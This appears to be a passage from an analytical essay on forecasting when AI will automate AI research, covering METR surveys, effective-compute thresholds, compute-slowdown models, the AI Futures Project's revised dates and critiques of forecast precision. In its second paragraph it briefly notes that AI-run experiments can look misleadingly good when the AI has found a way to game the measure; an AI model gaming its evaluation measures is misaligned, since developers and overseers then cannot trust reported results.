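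Pachocki expects something similar in AI research. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He gives the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). As ronbodkin presents Patel's argument, AI research has its own feedback loop. A developer can test an idea in a small model, see whether the gain survives in a larger one, and train AI to predict which gains will. On this view, even much of research taste is a skill that AI can practise against a clear score.

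The reply is that checking an idea by experiment is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. Suppose one in a thousand of an AI's ideas is right. With a proof checker, it can try 10,000 ideas and will almost certainly find a correct one and know which it is. If each idea needs a large training run and the developer can afford only 20, the chance that any of them works is about 2%. To raise that to 50%, roughly one idea in 30 would have to be right. The AI's judgement would have to be more than 30 times as good, and success would still be far less certain than with the proof checker. Experiments can also give misleadingly good results, for instance when the AI has found a way to game the measure.

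The strength of this reply depends on the kind of research. Many improvements to pretraining show up in small runs, and loss gives a clear measure at every size. The example of mathematics therefore supports Pachocki's prediction about pretraining better than it supports a prediction that AI will soon do the whole job of a research staff. Someone also has to decide which abilities a model should have and whether a higher score reflects them, and no checker exists for either decision.

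ronbodkin's model, which he built with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, makes this distinction explicit. An AI picks small experiments, and the developer runs the best result at full scale. One component of taste, which he calls transfer, determines how much of the gain survives the larger run. Another, validity, determines how much of the measured gain is a real improvement. ronbodkin lets transfer improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as Lifland and colleagues do for taste as a whole. He lets validity improve by only half a standard deviation, because its feedback is slow and hard to trust.

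The model then predicts AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. If validity improves as fast as transfer, the date is June 2027. The sixfold slower rate delays the date by only 20 months because the other parts of research keep speeding up. Both rates are assumptions, so the exact dates deserve little weight, but the comparison shows that judgement about real value could lag far behind without delaying automation by decades.

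### What parity would lead to

In a 2025 survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow if AI matched top researchers by 2027. They surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI or doing technical AI research, whom METR calls experts, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting. Participants gave the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown fivefold a year in those six years, it would have to grow 125-fold a year in the two-year period.

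| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Evidence of parity on month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate and brought the two groups' estimates close together. Scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027. A consensus among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers had a much larger effect on the expert group, who then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts' forecasts therefore depended heavily on whether "matching" meant doing better on set projects or being able to replace the staff.

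The deadline partly explains why the experts' estimate was only 20.5%, even for a world in which AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects. The two-year period had to begin by the start of 2027, so if AI reached parity at the end of that year and progress until then had been normal, 2028 alone would have to bring five years' worth of growth. A forecaster could expect parity to speed up research enormously and still answer no. The experts may also have considered parity likely already, so assuming it would change their estimate little.

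METR presents the results as suggestive only. The sample was tiny, only five of the eight experts had a degree or research experience in a relevant field, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. All of them also answered more than a year before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. A doubling is well short of a threefold increase, but it came when AI had matched top researchers only on particular tasks.

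Although the experts and superforecasters agreed about the speed of research, they disagreed about its effects. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical constraints and human intervention to limit the consequences even if research became much faster.

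## What the limits imply for forecasts

Nobody can measure in advance how much effective compute an AI needs to match the top human researchers, so every forecast depends partly on a guess about that threshold. The number of years until the threshold is reached is the logarithm of the threshold as a multiple of today's effective compute, divided by the logarithm of g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If the true threshold is k times the guess, the date moves by log(k) ÷ log(g) years, however far away the threshold is. In Kwa's simple model for METR, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate, setting the threshold a thousand times too low makes the forecast 2.7 years too early. At fourfold growth, the same mistake makes it five years too early.

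That tolerance lasts only as long as growth stays fast. Suppose a forecaster puts the threshold a million times above the present level and expects 13-fold annual growth, which gives a wait of 5.4 years. If growth turns out to be fourfold, the wait is ten years. The 4.6-year difference is much larger than the error that a threshold wrong by a factor of a thousand would cause at 13-fold growth. A forecaster who expects fast growth can therefore be less precise about the threshold, but relies more heavily on the growth rate.

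An error in the growth rate accumulates every year, while an error in the threshold counts only once, so a small error in growth can shift a forecast as much as a large error in the level. For example, a horizon of one working week must double nearly 13 times to reach the 130 years that Lifland once required. If it doubles every four months, the 10% error that ErnestScribbler allows for METR's doubling time shifts the forecast by about five months, as does the 2.3-fold error in the horizons themselves.

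The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which automation makes unlikely. Once AI does a useful share of the research, g depends on how capable the AI already is. Progress could then speed up, or slow down if chips run short or improvements become harder to find. The table starts from 13-fold growth and varies the time each further tenfold rise in effective compute takes.

| Growth | Years to a million times today's level | Years to a billion times | Cost of a thousandfold error |
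|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold every year | 10.0 | 14.9 | 5.0 years |
| 13-fold every year | 5.4 | 8.1 | 2.7 years |
| Each tenfold rise takes 20% less time than the last | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 years |
| Each tenfold rise takes 20% more time than the last | 8.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 years |

The same mistake about the threshold shifts the forecast by seven months in one case and almost ten years in another. People who disagree about whether automated research would accelerate will therefore disagree about how much the threshold matters, even if they accept the same measurements of present growth.

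### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen to METR's time-horizon trend if developers could no longer increase their compute at the old rate. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. They also assume that experiment compute alone determines how fast methods improve, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference.

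Under the second assumption, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute. If compute grows more slowly, training runs grow more slowly and so does efficiency. Whitfill and his co-authors add two observations, that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates up to 2025. It follows that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth),

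with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute went from growing fourfold a year to growing twofold, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods. The logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and for 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient balance of text and parameters. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and they don't consider two families decisive. They also didn't test whether experiment compute alone drives better methods, which is the more doubtful assumption.

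The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper at its past rate. Growth stays close to the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. Compared with simple extrapolation, a one-month horizon arrives four years later at 50% success (2033 instead of 2029) and seven years later at 80% success.

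A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period. Suppose the doubling time goes from seven months to 14 at the start of 2028. A milestone that is four doublings away at that point comes 28 months late, and one that is eight doublings away comes 56 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone when the slowdown begins.

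These forecasts are conditional, and one of their conditions, the assumed doubling time, is already out of date. At the faster doubling time reported in November 2026, the one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown, so the four-year delay would disappear. The slowdown could still delay milestones that need many more doublings.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more serious problem for the theory, because it attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's help, whereas Whitfill and colleagues rule out any effect from labour. Tadepalli's argument that Anthropic's research compute grew unusually fast could explain part of the difference. Whitfill and colleagues' calculation is best used to estimate the delay if experiments limit research and AI labour can't make up for it.

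### A test on past models

Forecasters can rarely check a threshold for automated research against history, but they can check whether inputs predict benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for predicting these scores, using data on 38 models. Each method uses either training compute or release date to predict a score, either directly or by first predicting a general measure of ability.

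They tried two general measures. One, called PC-1, is the single number that captures most of the variation in a model's results across many benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. To imitate real forecasting, they divided the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

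| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute was a slightly better predictor than the date in direct forecasts, but the date was clearly better in forecasts that used an intermediate measure. The method that went from compute to Elo was the worst of all. Each group had few leading models, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

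The date probably predicted well because it reflects everything that improves with time, including methods and compute. The compute figures covered only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or the computation used when answering. In a different comparison that included all the models instead of just the leading ones, compute predicted better, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for the date. This is presumably because small and large models often come out in the same month.

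Release dates are still no safer as a basis for long forecasts. Extrapolating from them works while compute and methods keep improving together as they did before, but it can't predict a slowdown in either. The backtest included no such slowdown. It also covered scores on existing benchmarks from one group of models to the next, which are much easier to predict than a new ability several years away.

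Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how leading models would score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, at the start of 2026. They predicted 54% for models working with a simple set of tools and 87% for models whose developers had tuned the tools and prompts to the benchmark. That 33-point gap is larger than any error in the table. The choice of forecasting method can therefore matter less than the assumption about how much effort will go into getting good results from the model.

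### How one team's dates moved

The longest public record of revisions to an input-based model comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model had. The forecast for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone that allows a closer comparison between the two models, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

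New evidence explained only a little of the five years added to the forecast. About two years came from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before it can do all the coding. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year. Counting experiment compute as an input, which the old model had left out, added another. Changes to various estimates added the last year, including about seven months from slower-than-expected growth in the 80% time horizon.

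Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Evidence contributed more to this change than to the previous one. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. On a plain exponential trend, that shortens ten doublings by 15 months.

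Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at his new rate. A reader who saw only the new date could have attributed the whole change to faster progress, although part of it came from the lower requirement.

By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland and colleagues had added two more ways of setting the threshold, based on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. They acknowledged in a note that they might unconsciously have chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried to choose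 them without looking at the results.

That agreement did little to guard against error. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the whole team expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI, which was very unlikely under their own model, was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

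The largest correction of 2025 therefore moved the model away from what its developers now believe. The correction itself was reasonable, because the old model assumed that a lasting doubling of research effort would permanently double the pace of progress, even though improvements get harder to find. Perhaps that mistake had partly offset another, such as an underestimate of how quickly AI would become useful in research, in which case correcting only the first could improve the model but make its forecast date worse.

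The group also does a cruder check by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the range was 70% to 90%. According to Lifland and colleagues, a 75% pace would mean the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, earlier than any of the three medians they published that month.

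### Most forecasters expected too little

Other people's forecasts have mostly erred on the slow side too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

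Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, made some large forecasting errors. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

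The largest forecasting error was in pure mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and it had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. Even AI 2027, which many readers thought extreme, underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It projected that the largest one would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

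Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd had also misread the early part of the curves. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled is a sign of rapid progress.

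A single change of trend caused many of the misses in this record, so they are weak grounds for moving every forecast earlier. Forecasters who now extend the fast trend will overestimate progress if it ends. People also didn't underestimate everything, since Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record is good evidence against assuming that progress will soon return to its old pace, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI could replace a research staff.

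### Whether the models give false precision

titotal, the physicist who criticised the AI 2027 model, objects to more than its choice of curve. In physics, people expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to have passed tests against data before anyone acts on its predictions, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would only make people overconfident. The better course is to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and avoid any that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

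*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that nobody should trust the model completely, but argues that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, law school has a large upfront cost and a benefit spread over a whole career, so someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it will have little effect on that career. The response argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", since the real alternative to a model is unaided intuition.

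They also doubt that "extreme uncertainty" is much of a guide by itself. It could mean an equal chance of human-level AI in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to company leaders who expect it within two or three years. Those beliefs assign very different probabilities to the near future, so they call for very different plans.

The episode supports both sides. titotal could find a bug in the forecast because it came from a model with published code rather than from a hunch. Fixing that bug alone moved the median nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. But for months readers had relied on a date that was wrong by more than two years on the model's own assumptions,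 and nothing in its charts indicated the error.

Forecasts based on intuition are no steadier than those based on formal models. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI as good as the best human researchers was at most a couple of years away. He used no formal model, and his date moved as far as the AI Futures Project's had. He explains his reasons at length, but readers can't change one of them and see how far the date would move.

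Developers can also be wrong to trust a model over their own intuition. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's model gave later dates than he would have guessed, which was roughly the events of AI 2027 delayed by a year or two. He decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Less than a year later, his forecast was closer to the intuition. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, and Lifland had the opposite instinct with the earlier model. He wanted to add time, which looked right for a while.

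On balance, the case for explicit models is stronger because their errors are easier to identify. When Alexander reviewed Cotra's 2020 forecast, he could trace most of the error to growth rates because she had written them down. METR's finding of a large acceleration counted as a clear failure of the AI Futures Model because the model had given it a probability in advance. But titotal is right about the dates. A median of "November 2027" contains no information about the month and very little about whether the year is 2027 or 2029.

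### Extrapolating from measured acceleration

In November 2026, Cotra tried a different method, which starts from the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic and her inference that AI might be multiplying research labour roughly tenfold. It doesn't need a brain or a time horizon to set the threshold. More capable models should multiply research labour further, which would produce still more capable models sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

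For example, at twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth then takes half as long as the one before, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and any amount of progress fits into 12 months. If each instead takes 10% less time than the one before, five years' worth takes about two years and ten years' worth takes more than three. With no further acceleration, five years' worth takes two and a half years and ten years' worth takes five. METR measured the first step, but the rest of the calculation depends on how quickly the speedup compounds, which nobody has measured.

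The starting figure of a twofold speedup is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's view that AI was the main cause. Easy improvements run out faster when research speeds up, so some of each new model's help is needed to keep progress at double the old rate.

Davidson thinks the finding is strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, because AI is already better at it, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of pace rules out the view that a lack of experiments would immediately stop any speed-up. But a shortage of experiments could still start to limit progress later, which he had always found more plausible, and some new methods may appear only when training runs get larger.

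Cotra's method is therefore most useful for the next few months. It uses the most direct measurement of the pace of research, and a second measurement in 2027 would test whether the acceleration compounds. For longer-range forecasts, it replaces a guess about the threshold with a guess about the rate of acceleration, and the forecast date is even more sensitive to that rate than to the threshold.

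### How to read a published date

Forecast dates can refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's August medians were for an AI that replaces the coders, whereas its November forecast was for one that replaces all the researchers, so comparing the years alone understates how much the team's views had changed. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The range matters as well as the median. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

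The next step is to find the threshold and check whether someone measured it, extrapolated it from a trend, or guessed it. The present level, which forecasters often know less well than they imply, needs the same check. Both should be in the same units as the growth rate.

The small model that Lifland and colleagues published in August is an example of good practice because it uses only three numbers. It assumes that the speed-up in coding from AI, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at twofold, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an Automated Coder at 20-fold. The speed-up minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows the results of changing one number at a time.

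| Change | Reason to consider it | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 32-fold | The full AI Futures Model's median | September 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2-fold | Top of the range in a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4-fold | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Estimate from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
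| Doubling time of 10 months | Twice Kokotajlo's figure | Early 2030 |

The threshold matters least here. Switching between the two estimates of the present speed-up moves the forecast date by 20 months, so a better study of how much AI helps programmers today would improve this forecast more than further work on defining an Automated Coder.

A forecaster can judge an assumed growth rate by comparing how long the trend has to continue with how long it has already lasted. AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has so far. METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019, which would justify extending them for several years. But the doubling time of about four months dates only from 2024, so a forecast that relies on it into the 2030s assumes it will last much longer than it has so far. Knowing what drives the growth also helps,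 because spending on chips, better methods and help from AI can each slow down for different reasons.

Finally, it helps when forecasters state what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, or if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. He would move them later if revenue only doubled. Time horizons kept growing at that pace, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, and he moved his dates earlier.
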